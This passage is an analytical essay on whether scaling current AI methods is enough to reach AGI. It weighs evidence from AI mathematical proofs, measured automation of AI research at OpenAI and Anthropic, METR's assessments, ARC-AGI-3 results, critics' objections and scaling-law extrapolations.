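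In the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, Gebru and Bender (2026) wrote that the mathematical achievements companies had promoted over the summer proved less novel than they looked once experts examined them. Companies do have an incentive to oversell, and an AI can look original by finding a forgotten paper. But that criticism is much harder to apply to the October and November proofs, because a specialist called the construction behind one of them completely new.

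Sceptics can still object that mathematics suits current methods unusually well. Lean, a proof-checking language, can verify every step of a formal proof, so it can provide reliable feedback for reinforcement learning. The problems also came with exact statements and decades of partial results. An AI that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture might be unable to manage a small office for a month, remember what its colleagues asked for, or notice that the work has stopped being useful.

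The reply is that a checker only judges a finished proof and gives little help in choosing which construction to try. Blind search would almost never find one as long and unusual as these, so the models must have some way to recognise promising directions before they know the answer. That is part of what people usually mean by insight, and it is good evidence against the claim that current systems can only recombine familiar material. It is much weaker evidence about lasting memory, because a proof doesn't require a system to learn from months of experience. GPT-5 scored zero on lasting memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

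The proofs also support the second step only if the models behind them use current methods, which outsiders can't confirm.

### How much AI research AI now does

The most detailed measurements of AI doing AI research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% of these without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. These were real tasks from the company's own work, so the results partly answer the complaint that benchmarks are too tidy.

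Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached as much as $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

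Staff chose which tasks to hand over, which could bias the figures either way. If researchers give agents only the work they expect them to finish, the success rate overstates how much of the research AI could do. But researchers also hand over more ambitious tasks as agents improve. The rise from 23% to 46% may therefore understate the progress, because the October tasks were harder than the March tasks of the same length.

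These results look modest beside METR's. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their time horizon on OpenAI's work is probably between two and three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours that METR measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times longer than what OpenAI found on its own staff's work, and 41 times longer than what Google found. Naam derived them from a general index of AI capability, not directly from METR's measurements. Some company tasks may also be impossible for anyone, as Naam acknowledges, which would lower the AI's success rate even though a person would have done no better.

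How much the gap matters depends on whether it is stable. If AI were improving tenfold each year on messy work, as it is on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about eighteen months. Naam argues that AI is improving much more slowly on real work and that the gap is widening, but the comparison with OpenAI's data covers only June to October, which is too short a period to distinguish a slower trend from a few slow months.

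OpenAI's account also leaves a large role for people. In September it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Staff still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, which are the abilities needed to find a missing idea.

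In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its AI model, Claude, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic got these figures by having its own models rate the work. The models might give Claude too much credit or mistake a confident summary for evidence of leadership. The increase would still be informative if they made the same mistakes in both months, but they may have overrated Claude more in August because its reports had become more polished.

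In May, the outside evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence on the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people estimate such things.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best answer so far to the objection that companies measure themselves. METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test results, computation and headcount. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice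 as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

That estimate is imprecise. The main analysis gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

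METR separately reviewed the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026). It agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. On that point, METR thought AI might be further along than Anthropic did, which is slight evidence against the reasonable suspicion that Anthropic exaggerates its progress to impress investors.

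Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. This strengthens the third step of the argument but complicates the first. If models are improving faster because AI helps people find better training techniques, some of the progress comes from research rather than size. People who count better algorithms as scaling can easily accept that, but those who mean only more chips, more data and larger models have to explain why the recent acceleration came from elsewhere.

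Some experimental evidence suggests that better models make people faster at research. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because assignment was random, this difference is less likely to come from more skilled participants choosing the newer model. But the pilot tested only one task, which had a clear numerical score, and AI does best on tasks of that kind.

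Faster work on one part of research doesn't speed up the whole by the same amount. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, considered the case where non-coding work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half choosing and interpreting experiments, and every project needs both. If AI makes the coding instant, she can spend all her time on the other half, but she finishes only twice as many projects.

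Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If the bottleneck were strict, this could happen only if each project now used far more code. So either the other work is less of a bottleneck than in Kwa's example, or much of the extra code adds little. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration suggests that much of it does add little, at least to the models' abilities.

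### From "AI will find the missing idea" to "scaling is enough"

Even if the first three steps are right and AI research is speeding up a lot, it doesn't follow that scaling is enough. The fourth step is a prediction that someone or something will find any missing idea, so current methods may still need a breakthrough.

Let q be the probability that scaling current methods reaches AGI by some deadline. Let r be the probability that, if scaling alone falls short, someone finds what is missing and makes it work in time. The probability of AGI by the deadline is then:

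P(AGI) = q + (1 − q) × r

A hypothetical developer might put q at 30% and r at 20%, for a total of 44%. If its staff then saw AI agents doing more and more of their research and raised r to 80%, the total would rise to 86%, while q would stay at 30%. The developer could then say that AGI is very likely and still sincerely say that it doesn't know whether scaling is enough.

Automated research might raise q as well. AI can write more efficient training code, generate better practice problems and fix badly scored ones, all of which help developers get more from existing methods. But if AI invents a new kind of memory or finds a replacement for the transformer, that counts toward r.

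A defender of scaling could say that this distinction is too fussy. If scaled-up current systems invent the missing piece themselves, then scaling did lead to AGI, with one extra step. That may be right about what caused AGI, but it doesn't settle whether current methods are enough, because AGI would still have required a breakthrough, even if a machine made it. The distinction may hardly matter to a government preparing for AGI, but it matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to fund research into alternatives.

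The indirect argument also needs evidence that AI can help find the right kind of idea. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the most encouraging example, because it required a new construction. In AI research, as in mathematics, researchers can test many ideas with few resources. They can train a small model with a new design, compare it with a standard one of the same size, and discard the failures. A company with enough chips could have thousands of agents run this search at once.

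Some ideas are much harder to test that way. A design that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a system meant to learn from months of experience may take months to evaluate. OpenAI expects computation to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. And if AI lacks the judgement to choose good research directions, it would need that same judgement to search well for a way to acquire it.

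People can supply that judgement for now, so AI doesn't have to make the discovery alone. But how soon the discovery comes depends on how far away it is. If research goes twice as fast, an idea that would have taken two years takes one, but an idea that would have taken twenty still takes ten. Anyone who expects even the distant idea soon has to believe that research will keep accelerating. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. But a year of faster research may not be enough if nobody yet knows what is missing.

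## Why do others expect current methods to fall short?

Critics of scaling disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks language models lack an understanding of how the world works. François Chollet thinks developers have mistaken a large stock of skills for the ability to learn. Others object that a model stops learning when its training ends, or that developers will run out of data, chips or money. These objections imply different failures, though people often merge them into the slogan that language models are a dead end. Events in 2026 weakened some of the objections far more than others.

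Hardly any of these critics think AGI is impossible. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, is typical. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025), he wrote that AGI is achievable but that he doesn't think large language models will get us there. In the formula P(AGI) = q + (1 − q) × r, he puts q, the chance that scaling alone works, close to zero, but he can still give any value to r, the chance that someone supplies the missing piece in time.

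### LeCun and world models

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, argues that intelligence needs a world model. This is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen next and what would happen if it acted differently. He thinks text is a poor source for one because people rarely write down what everybody already knows about objects. Predicting video pixel by pixel doesn't work either, in his view, because the system wastes its capacity on details that nothing can predict, such as how every leaf on a tree will move. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds an alternative to language models.

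In a 2022 paper, he proposed a different design, the joint embedding predictive architecture. It converts a scene into an abstract summary that leaves out unpredictable detail, then predicts the next summary instead of the next image. To plan, the system simulates sequences of actions in its world model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

LeCun has also used a short calculation against any model that writes its answer one word at a time. If each word has a probability e of being a mistake that ruins the answer, then the chance that an answer of n words is correct is:

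P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If a model got one word in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-word answer would be free of errors 37% of the time and a 10,000-word answer less than once in 20,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Models trained by reinforcement learning often notice a mistake and go back, so the formula doesn't describe them. If it did, they would almost never complete long proofs or the 27-hour tasks in METR's November results.

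Another of LeCun's predictions failed sooner. In a 2022 podcast, he said that even a vastly larger text model would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. By 2023, language models were answering such questions correctly.

The most direct evidence about world models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games on which OpenAI reported a score of 99% for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, examined how Astra played. It reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model turned each new game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. In one game, it noted the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several moving parts, then worked out what each control did. Astra's representation of the game fits LeCun's own description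 of a world model, though it is a small one.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, since he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He was right that AI needed a new design if OpenAI built special machinery for handling symbols. But if Astra learned to write symbols because OpenAI scaled up its training, scaling produced what he said it couldn't. OpenAI doesn't discuss the architecture, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

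LeCun's objection is still strong when applied to the physical world. ARC-AGI-3 games are two-dimensional and turn-based, so a player can write down everything that matters in a line or two, which nobody can do for a real scene such as a kitchen with a toddler in it. That difficulty would be a serious obstacle under the definition of AGI Hassabis gave in January, which included physical skills, and a much smaller one under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which doesn't.

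### Chollet's test of learning

Chollet, a former Google engineer and a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes an argument that doesn't depend on how a system represents the world. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he wrote that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Without its weightings, his formula looks roughly like this:

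intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)]

The difficulty of generalising is how much a task differs from anything the system has met before. Suppose two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the player who needed ten hands is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can, as efficiently as they do.

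ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is meant to measure this directly. According to the blogger ddxgz, it has 135 small games. ARC Prize divides them into public, semi-private and fully private sets. The games use no language, need no outside knowledge and come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a route to it. In the technical report, Chollet (2026) found that people could solve every game while the best AI systems scored below 1%. Newer models did no better that spring, with ddxgz reporting 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

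Scaffolds then began to raise scores on the public games while the models' parameters stayed fixed. *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists two entries from ARC Prize itself. A general-purpose scaffold with memory and the ability to run code scored 5.2% in May. Another had scored 95.3% in April, but people had built as much human intelligence into it as they could, so most of the thinking behind that score was human.

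A score on the public set is weak evidence of a model's ability, because anyone can study those games and write a scaffold to suit them. ARC Prize lists such scores as self-reported on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* and doesn't normally check them. When it announced the first milestone awards in its 2026 competition, ARC Prize mentioned that one entrant had found results on the public games to be an unreliable guide to the competition leaderboard. The same entrant had built an elaborate framework that generated several possible moves and chose between them, but had its best run with all of that switched off.

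But some scaffolds make a large difference without adding any human knowledge. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, shortened the record of a long game so that it fit in the model's context window. The score tripled with both turned on. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Its earlier scores were low partly because it kept losing its earlier reasoning.

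In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games in two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table also includes December results for newer models, reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard setup | With provider's adapter |
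|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The title claim of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is about half right. The harness added 37 points, but it contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model retain its own thoughts. Without it, Astra still scored 62.7%, a few months after the best models had scored less than half a percent. Current methods account for the full 99.9% if they include harnesses, and for 62.7%, still a huge improvement, if they include only the model.

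Chollet's distinction between skill and learning still holds and is a good reason to distrust exam results. But many people took it to mean that language models would stay hopeless at unfamiliar tasks, and that prediction has failed. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Good results don't require a giant model either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using a freely available model made to fit on a single graphics card. The system's agents tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and recorded the confirmed rules and discarded guesses in files, without any training of the model's parameters on the test games.

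A defender of Chollet could reply that counting actions leaves out most of the experience his formula includes. Astra may have learned each game in a few dozen moves, but only after training on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and perhaps on many similar games made for practice. If so, some of what looks like quick learning is skill it already had from training. Outsiders can't rule that out, because they don't know what OpenAI trained it on.

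ARC Prize is already preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, to test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. The organisation says that its benchmarks must advance as AI does, and that they measure whatever gap remains. That's a sensible way to run a benchmark but a poor basis for confidently predicting that current methods will fall short, because a sceptic who changes tests each time AI passes one can never be proved wrong. The autumn's mathematical proofs also suggest that AI may be closer to creating new ideas than the new test implies.

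### Learning after training

After six months at a small firm, an accountant knows which clients pay late, which spreadsheet not to trust, and what her boss means by "urgent". A model in the same job can write such things down and reread its notes, but the work doesn't change the model itself, because developers normally freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. In January, Hassabis included continual learning, the ability to keep learning as the accountant does, in his list of missing innovations.

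In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI companies' spending supports this objection. He noted that developers train models on particular office skills, such as making PowerPoint slides, which they wouldn't need to do if they expected the models to learn on the job or to automate AI research soon. He also found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn from experience would discover the algorithm for AGI.

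The point about spending isn't very strong. A company could train a model to make slides even if it expects that training to be obsolete in three years, because customers will pay for the slides now. The claim about automated researchers has also become harder to defend, since AI has found new mathematical constructions without first gaining a lasting memory. The claim might still hold for discoveries that depend on years of accumulated experience.

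Developers can't just keep training a released model, because a network loses old abilities as it learns new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Patel discussed it in September 2026 with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, and with Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, two smaller AI companies. According to 张's Chinese account, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that training on examples causes this forgetting after a few hundred small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters much less, so it preserves old abilities better but can add little new knowledge. Millidge described a basic tension between a network's ability to change and its stability, and said that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving. This is why companies still start again with a new base model.

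Companies could work around the problem without any new idea by updating their models more often. The three researchers expected the interval between releases to shrink from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour, at which point they would regard continual learning as solved. The coding company Cursor already does something similar, checking a new version of its model every five hours and releasing it only if it has improved. Frequent updates might work well for knowledge that every user needs. It is less clear that they would help a model learn about one accountant's boss, unless each firm had its own copy, and then every copy would have the forgetting problem again.

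Notes are the other substitute, and two attempts at ARC-AGI-3 show that an AI can use them to learn a game without changing its parameters. Frieder's agents had nine hours for the whole test. Faisal reports that the winning entry in the competition's paper track, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. Neither attempt shows that the method would keep working for months, by which time the record would be enormous and some of what matters would be hard to write down, just as experienced negotiators often can't explain how they know when to stop talking.

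Continual learning is probably the best objection the sceptics have left, but some of them weaken it by claiming too much. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems (continual learning, hierarchical planning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability) and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. ARC-AGI-3 contradicts this on planning and generalisation. METR's results contradict it on reliability, since a model that made mistakes at every stage of a long task couldn't finish half of the day-long ones. Data efficiency is a better example, because children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words in a training set.

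### Data, cost and diminishing returns

A person can accept that scaling works in principle and still think it will become too expensive. In the best-known early scaling law, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, prediction error is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. Under that law, ten times the computation cuts the error by only about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the computation. Training text is also limited. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

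Those figures look worse than they are, since a small drop in prediction error can accompany a large gain in ability. Developers also found other things to scale, including reinforcement learning and the time a model spends thinking about each answer. But thinking time has limits too. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think. A developer can easily raise thinking time from one minute to one hour. Another sixtyfold increase would take it to two and a half days, and a third to five months. Companies would need far more chips to offer that to millions of people, and they can't build chips nearly as fast as they lengthened thinking time.

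For that reason, analysts came to expect slower progress, but METR's time horizons have grown faster. More reasoning can even save money. In the standard setup, running Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000 at its highest effort setting, compared with $48,000 at medium effort, because it solved the games in fewer moves.

Still, spending on chips can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long before it exceeds what any company can borrow, and if AGI requires more spending than that, scaling won't reach it in practice. This supports answering "no" only when the question sets a limit on scale. The argument doesn't show what a model with unlimited computation could do, so it could hold even if LeCun and Chollet are wrong.

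### How many researchers doubt that scaling is enough?

The best-known evidence on expert opinion is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. For its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) asked 475 people how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and about 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey question covers every current approach, not just language models, so it is close to the sufficiency question.

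Of the respondents, 67% were academics and 53% were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Only 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, so the group was not a cross-section of the people building AI. University researchers can't afford the largest training runs, so they have something to gain if ideas matter more than computing power. Company researchers have the opposite incentive, and they have also seen unpublished results.

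The 76% is a share of people, not a probability. Someone who gave scaling a 30% chance and someone who gave it 10% would presumably both have ticked "unlikely". A developer who says "we don't know, but probably not" could belong to this majority. The survey is therefore much better evidence that experts doubted scaling in early 2025 than that they were sure it would fail.

It is also old for this field. When AAAI published the report in March 2025, the best AI systems had a time horizon of about an hour. The report's expert panel named long-term planning, continual learning, human-like memory of events and causal reasoning as weaknesses. AI has since improved greatly at planning, at least in games and software, but much less clearly at the rest. Some respondents would surely answer differently now, but those who were thinking mainly of memory would have little reason to.

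### "Not without one more idea"

Several of the most widely quoted doubters helped to build current methods. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that AI was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thought that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and he expected a system that learns as well as a human to arrive in five to twenty years. Seampoint's *We've Crossed the AGI Humility Threshold* reports his view as being that more chips are "never" going to deliver what Silicon Valley expects, but "never" is Seampoint's word. Sutskever had started a company to look for the missing ideas, which suggests he thought they could be found.

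Schulman has also been reported as more pessimistic than his recorded remarks suggest. In September 2026, a headline on the programmers' news site daily.dev said he thought chat models were "never going to get us to AGI". The article says he argued that skill at conversation and general intelligence are different things, but doesn't quote him. A few days earlier, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked his three guests to suppose that superintelligence hadn't transformed the world by 2036, and to give the most likely technical reason. Schulman said that models have worse judgement than people and can't check their own work well enough, so they keep getting stuck at their weakest points. He said people greet each new model as AGI, and after a month or so it "starts to feel dumb". He thought there might be more of these cycles than anyone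 expects.

Schulman was answering a hypothetical question, and his actual forecast is close to the opposite. He agrees with much of the sceptics' diagnosis but, according to 张, expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer within three to four years.

Marcus made the same kind of leap about Altman's views in about March 2026. Altman had said in a talk that he would bet there is another architecture to find that would be as big an improvement as the transformer was over its predecessor. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treated this as a concession that AGI requires such an architecture. But Altman could think that a better architecture exists without thinking that AGI requires it.

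In remarks quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, the investor Paul Graham said AI insiders often believe that AGI needs several new discoveries beyond scaling, and that those discoveries will come, judging by the past rate. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is less sure that faster research will produce such discoveries. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that AI will surpass people at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, but he expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

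They disagree about what sort of idea is missing. O'Neill told Patel that the transformer with reinforcement learning might be a long way from the best learner that could run on a chip. He compared AI to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which looks like a smooth curve but depended on a long series of separate inventions. If current systems can't produce the next invention, progress could stall. His example of a hard one, in 张's account, was the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, chose to train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text. That change in approach didn't come from improving a score, and a thousand agents told to build a better game-player might never have thought of it.

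## Can the evidence available now settle the question?

In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls so regularly as developers add computation that they could forecast a large model's error from small ones. People who expect scaling to work often cite this regularity. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues call the question of whether scaling is enough to reach general intelligence "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". They split it into whether scaling will keep producing gains and whether those gains lead to general intelligence. There is good evidence that the gains will continue, but much less evidence about whether they lead to general intelligence.

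### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law usually has this form:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the model's average error in predicting the next word, and C is the amount of training computation. E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "My sister lives in" will end. A is the removable error when C is 1, and a sets how quickly that error shrinks as C grows. The 2020 law, under which ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11%, is the special case in which E is zero and a is 0.05.

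This formula follows from a more detailed one, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give in roughly this form:

L = E + B/N^β + G/W^γ

N is the number of parameters, W is the number of words in the training text, and researchers fit the other constants to data. Training computation is proportional to N × W, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can train a larger model only by using less text. If the developer finds the best split, the exponent a equals βγ/(β + γ). For example, when β and γ are both 0.3, a is 0.15.

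Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 1.7, A is 0.3, a is 0.15, and C is 1 for today's largest training run. The error is then 2.00. Ten times the computation would reduce it to 1.91, and a thousand times would reduce it to 1.81. Researchers calculate this error from the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. An error of 2.00 means the model typically gave the right word a probability of 13.5%, and 1.81 means 16.4%. A developer could forecast these improvements correctly and still not know whether the larger model could run a small office.

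Part of the problem is that L is an average over every word. Suppose one word in 10,000 is the answer to a hard calculation, and the model gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand. If it learns to do the calculation and that probability rises to 90%, its error on those words falls by 6.8. But the average error falls by less than 0.001, which is under a hundredth of the drop from the first tenfold increase in computation. An important ability could therefore appear, or fail to appear, without visibly changing the curve.

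Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Sarma and colleagues cite research suggesting that many of these jumps result from how researchers score answers. Progress often looks smooth when researchers measure the probability a model gives to the right answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. That helps with forecasting, but someone who uses a model to prepare a tax return still needs the return to be correct.

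Long extrapolations are also unreliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, using a separate sample of 128 small training runs each time. The curves matched near the data but diverged further out, because a distant forecast depends heavily on E, and their estimates of E varied widely. Their models were tiny, and a company with results from much larger ones could do better. But their laws extrapolated well over only about one order of magnitude, and Genewein and colleagues project that effective compute will grow by three orders of magnitude by the end of the decade.

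The formula also has no term for human ability. E is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction of text. Nobody knows how close to E a model's error would have to get for the model to be generally intelligent, or whether even reaching E would be enough.

### Predicting abilities from smaller models

Researchers have therefore tried to forecast scores on particular tasks, with mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As pretraining error fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict, or followed no trend. Results also depended on details of the setup. On one test of common sense, one research group's models improved steadily while another group's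 results went up and down, even though both groups used some of the same training text.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had much more success at Apple. They trained their own models, held the ratio of text to parameters fixed, and fitted this law to twelve popular tests:

−log Q = K / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, after a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and K and α are constants for each test. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, ten times the computation would raise the score to 65%, and a hundred times to 76%. The researchers then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used for fitting. Their predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics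 problems.

These results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training data and used well-known tests, while Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at more tasks and combined results from different groups. OpenAI had a similar success in 2023, when it forecast GPT-4's average result on a coding test from models that used as little as a thousandth of the computation.

But two choices by Krajewski and colleagues limit how far their law can be applied to AGI. They left out models that scored within five points of random guessing, because those results were too noisy, so their method works only after an ability has begun to appear. If no model can yet learn a job over six months, there are no results from which to project when one will. They also assumed that a model with unlimited computation would answer every question correctly, except in a variant of the law that allows for badly written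 questions. That assumption is reasonable for a test of school science, but anyone who used the formula to argue that scaling leads to AGI would be assuming the conclusion.

Newer methods are more accurate but have much the same limit. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses the training histories of freely available models to learn how scores tend to develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped formula, partly because it doesn't force every task to follow the same shape. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a way to rank models using measurements from a single pass through experts' worked solutions. This could help a developer choose the better of two designs, but that design might still fall far short of AGI.

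Pretraining error is a good guide to ability when the training data stays the same. Under that condition, Lourie and colleagues report in *Small-Scale Experiments*, models with the same error have much the same abilities, even abilities that nobody could have forecast. But developers change the data all the time. They also add reinforcement learning, longer answering time and scaffolds, none of which pretraining scaling laws include.

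Even a perfect forecast of compute would leave a wide range of possible outcomes. Genewein and colleagues consider one case in which each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability, and another in which ability grows in proportion to effective compute. A 1,000-fold increase would add three equal steps of ability in the first case and multiply ability by a thousand in the second. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that researchers can't tell these cases apart because no scale for AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Ten more points on a test, for example, might mean that a model is slightly better or that it has solved the only hard part of the test.

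### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon has more meaningful units than most tests, since it measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. If the horizon is h now and doubles every d months, the time until it reaches a longer horizon H is:

months = d × log₂(H/h)

The horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues found that it was doubling every 3.6 months. A work-month of about 167 hours is 6.2 times as long, or 2.6 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long, or 6.2 doublings away. The table compares the recent pace with the older doubling time of seven months.

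| Time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 9 months, September 2027 | 18 months, about June 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 22 months, about October 2028 | 43 months, July 2030 |

The doubling time matters more than the starting point. If the true horizon today were 12 hours instead of 27, each date in the faster column would come only about four months later. But the doubling time is uncertain too. In January, METR (2026) changed its tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the AI models hadn't changed. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake and cut some recent horizons by up to 20%, which would shift the dates by about a month at the faster pace.

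METR's time horizon grew from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. These two figures alone give a rough doubling time of 4.2 months (4.75 doublings in 20 months). At that pace, the horizon would reach a work-month 11 months after November 2026 and a work-year 26 months after.

Simple extrapolation has been fairly accurate so far. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 60% chance that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be between about 15 and 40 hours, and the November figure is well inside that range. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI could manage week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration lasted. At the November pace, the horizon would reach 40 hours in January 2027.

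But a trend can continue for years and then stop. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers have increased reinforcement learning very quickly because it started as a small part of their computing budgets, and that once it takes up a sizeable share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's figures by November, but the forecast extends through 2027.

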